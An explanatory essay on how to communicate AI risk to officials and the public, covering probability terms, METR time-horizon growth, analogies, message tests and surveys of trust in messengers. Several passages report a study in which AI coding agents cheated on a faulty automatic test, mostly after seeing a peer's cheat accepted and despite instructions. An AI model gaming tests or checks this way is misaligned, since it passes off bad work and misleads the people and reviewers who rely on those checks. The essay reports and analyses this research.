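Officials often prefer words to numbers. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale that matches phrases to probabilities, but it differs from the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

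| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

An analyst who followed the US scale would call a 10% chance of human extinction "very unlikely". That is correct, but it would probably reassure a listener who would never board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that people tested in 24 countries read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the error, so a speaker who has to use such a term should give the number with it.

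The US directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster who predicts sun is wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability, and the forecast itself may contain another probability. Similarly, someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and have very little confidence in that number.

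### Explaining fast growth

Exponential growth bias is people's tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant multiple. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series of numbers. Often, two thirds of them gave answers below 10% of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth first did not help.

The best-known growth figure in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

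A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. That is 3.33 doublings a year, or a factor of about 10. Someone who assumes linear growth would see that the horizon rose by 13.5 hours in the last 3.6 months and expect it to rise by another 13.5 hours every 3.6 months.

| Months from now | Straight line | Doubling every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
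| 3.6 | about 41 hours | 54 hours |
| 12 | 72 hours | about 270 hours |
| 24 | 117 hours | about 2,700 hours |

If the trend continues, the straight line is too low by a factor of 23 by the second year. Nobody knows whether it will continue, and small changes in the doubling time change the forecast a lot. The older estimate, a doubling every seven months, gives a yearly rise of about 3.3-fold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could put a model's time horizon off by a factor of 2.3. The rate of growth is therefore safer to quote than any one model's time horizon.

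Experts struggle with this too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure, on harder tasks, was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from it.

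A speaker addressing a lay audience can start with the doubling time. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, found that people underestimated growth less when they were given a doubling time instead of a growth rate. The speaker should then do the multiplication for the audience and say, for example, "about ten times in a year".

Communicators should also say what is doubling. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told its audience that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months, but it was the length of the tasks AI could complete that was doubling. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale exists on which one step always means the same improvement in AI, as one degree does for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,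 shows from METR's own data that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some quantities can grow exponentially only briefly. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 82% after three more rounds and an impossible 223% three rounds after that. A speaker who had just explained exponential growth could easily make the mistake of projecting the share this way.

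### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The 27 hours are how long the work would take a person, but the figure can be misread as how long an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents typically take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete.

The other misreading is that a company can hand over any job that takes a person less than 27 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, left the 50% success rate out of the headline. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of this form:

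chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the horizon of an older model, GPT-5, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.8. With the same b, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 5-hour tasks and 95% of the time on tasks of about 45 minutes. These figures are only an illustration, since newer models may have a different curve, but a hospital that needs 95% reliability should not plan around the 27-hour figure.

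"Half the time" is an average across tasks. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Someone who knows which tasks fall in which group can rely on the model more than the average suggests.

The type of task matters even more. A January note by one of the original study's main authors (METR, 2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026) calculates in *The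 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as what OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. One sentence can state the finding more accurately: "On software tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person about 27 hours, the best public models succeed about half the time."

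### Analogies

An analogy gives listeners a picture they already know, including details that don't apply to AI. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI used two of the most common analogies, pandemics and nuclear war.

| Analogy | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Rival states fear falling behind, and a mistake by one could harm everyone | Weapons need scarce materials that inspectors can track, while people can copy a model's files. Hospitals and schools have no use for warheads |
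| Pandemics | Harm can cross borders, and acting early matters | Most outbreaks have no manufacturer to regulate. Health officials also have records of past pandemics to estimate from |
| Aviation | A dangerous technology became safe through testing, incident reports and independent investigation | Engineers learned from many crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people |
| Science fiction | Listeners already know the idea of a machine that acts against its makers | Films tend to give the machine hatred or consciousness, and the argument about loss of control needs neither |

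Comparing AI to aviation appeals to officials because it suggests an ordinary programme of regulation. The comparison also assumes that people will be able to learn from failures, which is one of the points on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. And AI lacks much of what makes aviation safe. Barrett and colleagues point out that aircraft software has a standard that sets how much safety work each level of risk requires, while frontier AI has none.

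Audiences think of science fiction even when the speaker doesn't mention it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that scientists who talk earnestly about thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with fictional ones. Speakers can avoid this association by describing what a system did, as in "The agent wrote code to pass a faulty test."

Vaid calls cheating among agents "highly contagious". The pandemic analogy fits in one respect, because cheating passed between neighbours in the networks. But an infected person carries a virus everywhere, whereas the cheating mostly did not carry over when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. In that test, 39% of fresh agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen no cheat. A company that took "contagious" literally might try to quarantine agents, but it would do better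 to fix what its automatic check accepts.

### One study for four listeners

A speaker might put Vaid's result to a legislator like this:

> In a laboratory study, AI agents that rarely broke a rule when working alone usually broke it after seeing another agent's violation marked as accepted. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this. If a bill requires companies to test AI agents, it should specify whether they must also test them in groups.

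This version ties the finding to the wording of a bill, but it leaves out the model that never cheated. It also omits that the researcher set problems an honest agent could not fully pass, so a legislator may assume the agents broke the rule during normal work.

For an officer, the question is what happens after somebody spots the violation:

> On programming tasks, 94% of AI agents broke a rule after seeing a teammate's violation marked as accepted, compared with 7% of agents working alone. When an AI reviewer rejected the violations, 34% of the agents that saw them still broke the rule. Organizations should test a team of agents as a whole before deploying it, including whether a warning can reach the agents before the system accepts bad work.

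The advice about timing comes from another of Vaid's experiments. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. The officer's version leaves out most of the doubt about whether these findings apply outside programming. Vaid didn't test any military systems, and an officer might wrongly think the agents had ignored a commander.

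A company director needs something to ask the management:

> If our AI agents can see one another's work and one finds a shortcut that gets past an automatic check, the others could copy it. In a Harvard study, 7 of every 100 agents cheated on their own and 94 did after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, though one model never cheated. Which model do we use, and does its work have to pass a hidden test before we accept it?

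This version could mislead the director into thinking that buying a different model would solve the whole problem. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the setting. This version also leaves out that Vaid planted most of the first cheats, so the director can't tell from it how often the problem would start in the company's own systems.

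The version for a voter has to work without any background:

> Companies are starting to use teams of AI programs that share their work. In an experiment, when one program cheated on a test and the system accepted the result, most of the other programs that saw this cheated too, although they had been instructed not to. If your bank or hospital uses AI like this, you can ask who checks the programs' work.

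The version that says most models "cheated" is the easiest to remember and the least exact. It leaves out the numbers, "most" hides large differences between models, and "cheated" may suggest that they knew they were doing wrong. A voter who asks how worried to be should hear that the experiment used coding problems built around a faulty test, and that it did not measure how often this happens in banks or hospitals.

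## Which risk to raise first with the public

The voter's version of Vaid's study mentions a bank and a hospital but no larger danger from AI. A speaker could also present the study as early evidence that people may lose control of AI systems. Campaigners who worry about extinction disagree about which version the public should hear first.

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some advocates have since turned to the public. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told the newspaper there was a "massive awareness gap" and pointed to online video creators as a way to close it. The case for stating the extinction risk plainly is that people can't demand protection from a danger they haven't heard about. ControlAI has been just as direct with legislators,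 and more than 100 British parliamentarians have backed its campaign.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for raising risks to jobs and children first. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety), the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the agency Blue State. They think the extinction risk is real. But politicians respond to issues that voters rank high, voters rank AI low, and years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement.

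Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about a familiar harm will lead to laws that also cover unfamiliar ones. For example, several teenagers have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. To prevent more such deaths, a legislature might require safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They concede that a campaign could instead achieve only age limits for chatbots.

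Some critics don't want to raise extinction at all, because they fear that discussing it takes attention away from people AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

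| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded relatively well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest people |
| Inequality | Below average | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Below average | People aged 35 to 44 |
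| Existential risk | Last | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and did slightly better among the youngest adults. The paper's summary overstates this result by putting existential risk last "across all demographics".

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Pollsters use it because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give many of them high marks. Having to choose reveals an order. The simplest MaxDiff score is:

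score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each person saw 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person and roughly 3,500 times across the survey, which is plenty of data for comparing averages.

However, a MaxDiff score only compares a message with the others in the test. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero even if all 18 messages would persuade people to call, or none would. The scores can also make a small difference look large. If everyone finds the jobs message very slightly better than the extinction message, it will come out ahead every time the two are compared.

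The average can also hide a committed minority. Suppose 100 people each see a message once, and 10 pick it as the most compelling and 60 as the least. It scores −0.5, far below the 0 of a message that leaves everyone indifferent. It might still work well for a campaign that needs ten full-time volunteers, though one that wants a million signatures should avoid it.

People in the survey also only predicted what they would do, which matters when interpreting the jobs result. Focus group participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who finds a message about jobs very compelling may therefore respond by enrolling in a course rather than taking political action.

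Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower the average a lot. The mental health score was low largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. A better-written extinction message might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

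Research by Social Change Lab, a UK organization that studies social movements, also puts extinction at the bottom but has a different order at the top. In March 2026 it published a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults that measured their willingness to act after reading about a harm. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The organization also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*

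The risks rank differently again in surveys of what people worry about. Job loss was the leading fear in Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. But *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top of a list of 16 issues. Extinction's low rank in the message tests therefore looks fairly solid, while the case for raising jobs first is weaker.

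### Did concern about loss of control fall?

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI is steady, with around 60% of people worried in various polls. But according to a 2026 forum post, the Seismic Foundation found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

The paper is the better source. Seismic's own staff helped write it several months after the foundation's survey, and they argued that extinction warnings had failed. A halving would have been strong evidence for that argument, so they are unlikely to have left it out.

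Even so, the evidence for "steady" is thin. The paper cites two surveys. In 2023, the polling company Deltapoll carried out the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* in nine countries, including Canada and Japan. The Seismic Foundation (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Any difference between the two could come from the choice of countries or the wording of the questions.

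The results also depend on who counts as concerned. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* found that 31% of 1,509 US adults were extremely concerned about it in summer 2025, 27% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. A writer could accurately report that 31%, 58% or 85% of Americans were worried. Comparing everyone with some concern in one year with only the very concerned in another could easily produce a fall from 67% to 36%. That explanation is a guess, but the fall isn't safe to quote as a trend. The 67% and 36% figures also predate the rise in public concern in autumn 2026.

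### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. They borrow all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and dismiss the reminder. That might explain why a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention but little action. But it doesn't explain why messages about children did so well, or why focus group participants repeatedly brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

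Exponential growth bias probably makes people doubt how soon the danger could arrive, which could make a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years feel unrealistic. But the bias can't explain much of the ranking, because job loss ranked first, and a forecast that AI will soon take most office jobs depends on the same rapid progress.

The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they connect it to their own lives, and few can do that with extinction. This fits the success of the jobs and children themes, but not the rest of the ranking. Weapons of mass destruction, which hardly any Americans have experienced, did better than inequality and mental health. Even people without children ranked the children theme second. In Travis M.'s study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% worried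 more about themselves than about society.

Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that nuclear war is also an existential threat, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved public opinion on it. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. Their answer is reasonable, but it also means that an existential threat can mobilize people once they can picture it.

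A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely, as surveys cited in the paper found. A person may accept that extinction would be far worse than losing a job and still choose the message about jobs, because they expect only the job losses to happen.

### Experiments that measured beliefs

A message can also change what people believe without being the most popular. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student named Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read either no article or one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one described hopeful work on reducing the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

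The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read nothing. The article also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of that in the comparison group. This fits poorly with the idea that people simply shut out messages about death. However, readers found the article less credible, which reduced its effect.

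All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think that regulation would work. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear and hope both made people slightly more willing to read more or start a conversation about the risks.

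The experiment supports telling people what could be done about a danger as well as how bad it is. It doesn't settle whether to begin with extinction or jobs, because every article was about catastrophic risk. It used only one article per tone, so other differences between the articles could explain some of the results. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

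Short arguments have changed people's views much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* surveyed about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

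One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it only supported the claim that AI could contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates of the risk, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out of five and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The researchers call the project small and scrappy, but the results are a serious warning for anyone using a MaxDiff test to predict persuasion, because the argument people call compelling may not be the one that changes their minds.

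The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. A reader of the study suggested that it may have lowered many participants' estimates, because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe and those participants had started with a higher number.

Counterarguments also made a large difference. In the first round, each argument had objections listed below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Once the researchers removed the objections, estimates rose overall. A campaigner's message may therefore do well in a test without objections but fail in a televised debate, where an opponent will raise them.

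### Making a distant risk feel close

If extinction does badly because people can't relate it to their own lives, a speaker could try to make it more personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this with two other distant risks, cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Participants described their circumstances, an AI system used the answers to start a story about their lives, and they wrote the rest with its help. In the stories about science funding, for example, they had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because cuts had reduced the number of doctors in training.

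The researchers compared these people with a group who read a story by an expert on the same subject and a group who used the AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more effective the personal story was.

| Outcome | Science funding, 1,007 people | Satellite security, 894 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling that the risk is close, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
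| The same, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| The same, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote a personal story supported satellite security more than about 71% of those who read the expert's version. For science funding, the figure is about 56%. The personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but had a large effect on policy views only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because satellite security is less politically divisive. They also changed the questions between the experiments, so the topic may not account for the whole difference.

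Nobody in these experiments wrote about AI risk, but the satellite result suggests that people can come to care about a technical danger they have never experienced, at least for the length of a survey. Extinction would be harder to personalize than a satellite failure, which people would survive and could describe through details like a disrupted commute. A story about AI might work better if it covered the weeks before a disaster, when, for example, a hospital loses control of its systems. The story would then be about loss of control, with extinction as a possible consequence.

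### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the critics' worry with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a comparison group saw none. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

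The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The researchers ran the first tests in February and May 2024 and repeated them with 4,800 people in June. "Not significant" means the result could easily be due to chance after adjusting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | First test | June repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
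| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point. Only the −0.42 in the third row supports the idea that they distract people, and that effect disappeared in the larger repeat. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

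These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job loss. But people can rate every danger highly, while a legislature has limited time and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A campaign with 30 seconds of advertising is also limited, because time it spends on extinction can't be spent on jobs, even if viewers can worry about both.

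### Is it honest to lead with jobs?

Suppose a campaigner thinks that extinction is the greatest danger from AI but pays for an advertisement about AI taking people's jobs. The advertisement is dishonest if the campaigner doubts that AI will take many jobs. If the campaigner does believe it, honesty is harder to judge, because all speakers choose what to mention and none of them owes an audience a full list of their fears.

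A good test of a message is whether people get what it led them to expect. A law that makes companies test how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers helps teenagers, even if its supporters also hope to use the testing system for more dangerous AI. But someone who signs a petition to protect jobs has reason to feel tricked if it only calls for tests for biological weapons.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to present each familiar harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. They say publicly that one of their aims is to reduce catastrophic risk, which counts in their favour, but a voter who sees a campaign advertisement won't have read their paper. They could also argue that people wouldn't be better informed by a warning about catastrophic risk if most of them dismissed it.

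A strong argument for speaking plainly about extinction is that people can't decide how much to give up for safety unless they know what is at stake. Someone who worries only about jobs may be satisfied with money for retraining, while a campaigner who fears extinction may want to stop companies from building superintelligence. The campaigner will eventually have to ask for that, and supporters who had heard only about jobs may then wonder what else they weren't told. Trustworthiness is half of source credibility, so losing their trust could hurt the campaigner more than a poor score in a message test.

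One compromise is to mention both risks, one after the other. The script in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) starts with problems such as jobs and harm to children, builds up to the threat of AI acting on its own, and ends with proposed regulations. This answers most of the objection about honesty, though viewers who leave after the first minute would still miss the threat of AI acting on its own.

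Speaking plainly about extinction can also mislead people. Participants in the AI Impacts surveys started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% at a public event at Harvard with a talk and a conversation about existential risk. A speaker who believes 5% and leaves an audience at 70% has persuaded them of something the speaker thinks is false. Stated probabilities like these are unreliable, since they changed with the format of the question in the AI Impacts surveys, but speakers can at least give their own number and say how unsure they are.

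The campaigner with the jobs advertisement could be open about their motives in less than ten seconds by saying, "What worries me most is where this technology is heading, but people are already losing work to it." No experiment described here has tested whether a sentence like that would weaken the message.

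## Whom people believe about AI, in surveys and experiments

Many surveys have measured whom people trust about AI, and their rankings are fairly consistent. A few experiments have given people the same message from different sources and measured whether their opinions changed. So far, these experiments suggest that the source matters less than the rankings imply, at least when every source sounds competent.

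### Whom Americans say they trust

The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). They most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits, and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. The share was 29% among conservatives, 31% among Republican women and 35% among people who had never used AI.

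The share of people who trusted nobody was also high among those a safety campaign might expect to win over easily. It was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, and 26% among those who scored best on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The lowest scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

The survey was a project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and benefits if the public prefers academics to companies. But Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports much the same order in a Morning Consult poll from May 2026. The network released the poll on the day of its gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Independent scientists again came first, with 54% of adults trusting them "a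 lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the CEOs of AI companies a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all.

Trusting someone to make decisions is different from believing what they say. A voter could believe a scientist's warning and still want Congress to decide what to do about it.

The words "independent" and "at universities" probably affected these answers a great deal. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked its own panel of US adults about AI scientists as a group, the answers were much less favourable. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the panel's views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. More than 1,500 people answered each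 round. Scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

| What people rated | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

People rate AI scientists as less credible than scientists in general. Of the 13 items, the gap is largest on trustworthiness, at 0.59 points, compared with 0.26 on competence. Walter and colleagues put more emphasis on unintended consequences, on which AI scientists scored lowest. The ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had started using AI.

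People may have been picturing someone who works for an AI company. The panel's answers can't confirm that, but they suggest that an academic who speaks about AI should say early who pays for the research. Listing degrees and prizes would address the smaller of the two gaps. Fame may not help much, since *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites surveys in which Americans could not name any living scientist.

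All these respondents were American, and other countries may rank messengers differently. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical.

### Trust in company leaders

Company leaders are at or near the bottom of nearly every list. In a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of US adults said they had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*).

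Young adults judge AI executives more harshly. In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 70% did not trust Elon Musk and 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three quarters did not trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

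Many people may not know who Amodei is, so his low trust score doesn't show that his public warnings about AI have earned no trust. The published results include no "don't know" answers, so someone who had never heard of an executive may have picked "don't trust". Many people choose "don't know" when a poll offers it. In a Morning Consult poll for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 44% had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Mark Zuckerberg (Tech Oversight, 2026). Altman's low trust score among young adults may therefore also reflect a good deal of unfamiliarity.

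Some audiences trust an AI company CEO more than their member of Congress. The Washington AI Network poll asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation. Among all adults, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company CEO and 40% weren't sure. Among the 18% who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the CEO and 34% chose their member of Congress. A speaker at a technology conference could reasonably quote different people than a speaker at a town hall.

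### Differences between the parties

Americans disagree less by party about AI than about many other scientific subjects. In the Annenberg panel, liberals rated scientists more favourably than conservatives did, by 1.32 points for climate scientists, 0.85 for scientists in general and 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025, down from 0.48 a year earlier. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* quotes the lead author, Dror Walter, as saying that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

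A later survey also found that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI's risks. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society. The parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The University of Wisconsin–Madison ran the survey with money from its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute, none of which sells AI.

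Republicans and Democrats may worry equally about AI but want to hear about it from different people. The Pew Research Center found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. For journalists, the figures were 61% and 25% in a December 2025 Pew survey funded by the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Knight Foundation. These questions were about scientists and journalists in general. Still, a warning about AI starts at a much greater disadvantage with Republicans when it comes from a newspaper than when it comes from a scientist.

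Even when the source is a scientist, it may help to talk about the research more than the researcher. *Public perception of scientists* cites earlier work in which conservatives viewed scientific research positively but the scientific community negatively.

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their views of AI companies. Each year, Axios and the polling company Harris rank the reputations of well-known firms. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Harris's chief executive told Axios (2026) that every AI firm in the ranking except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". Neither result covers AI scientists, and the Annenberg data on them end in February 2025, so views of scientists may have changed too.

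### Experiments that changed the source

To test whether a trusted messenger changes more minds, researchers can run an experiment that keeps the text almost the same and randomly varies who it seems to come from. A survey can't show this, because people who trust scientists differ in many other ways from people who don't.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans that was funded by a Canadian public research grant. Some participants read that AI could cut the energy use of buildings, and others read that it could use as much electricity as a whole country. In each group, half the texts cited a scientific study or a scientist, and half cited a news article. A comparison group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

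| Text | Source: scientist | Source: news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content moved people by 20 to 30 points and the source by two at most. Of the many other outcomes, the source made a significant difference to only one, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. (A sentence in the discussion says the messenger did have an impact, but it contradicts the results and the abstract, and the word "not" has probably dropped out.)

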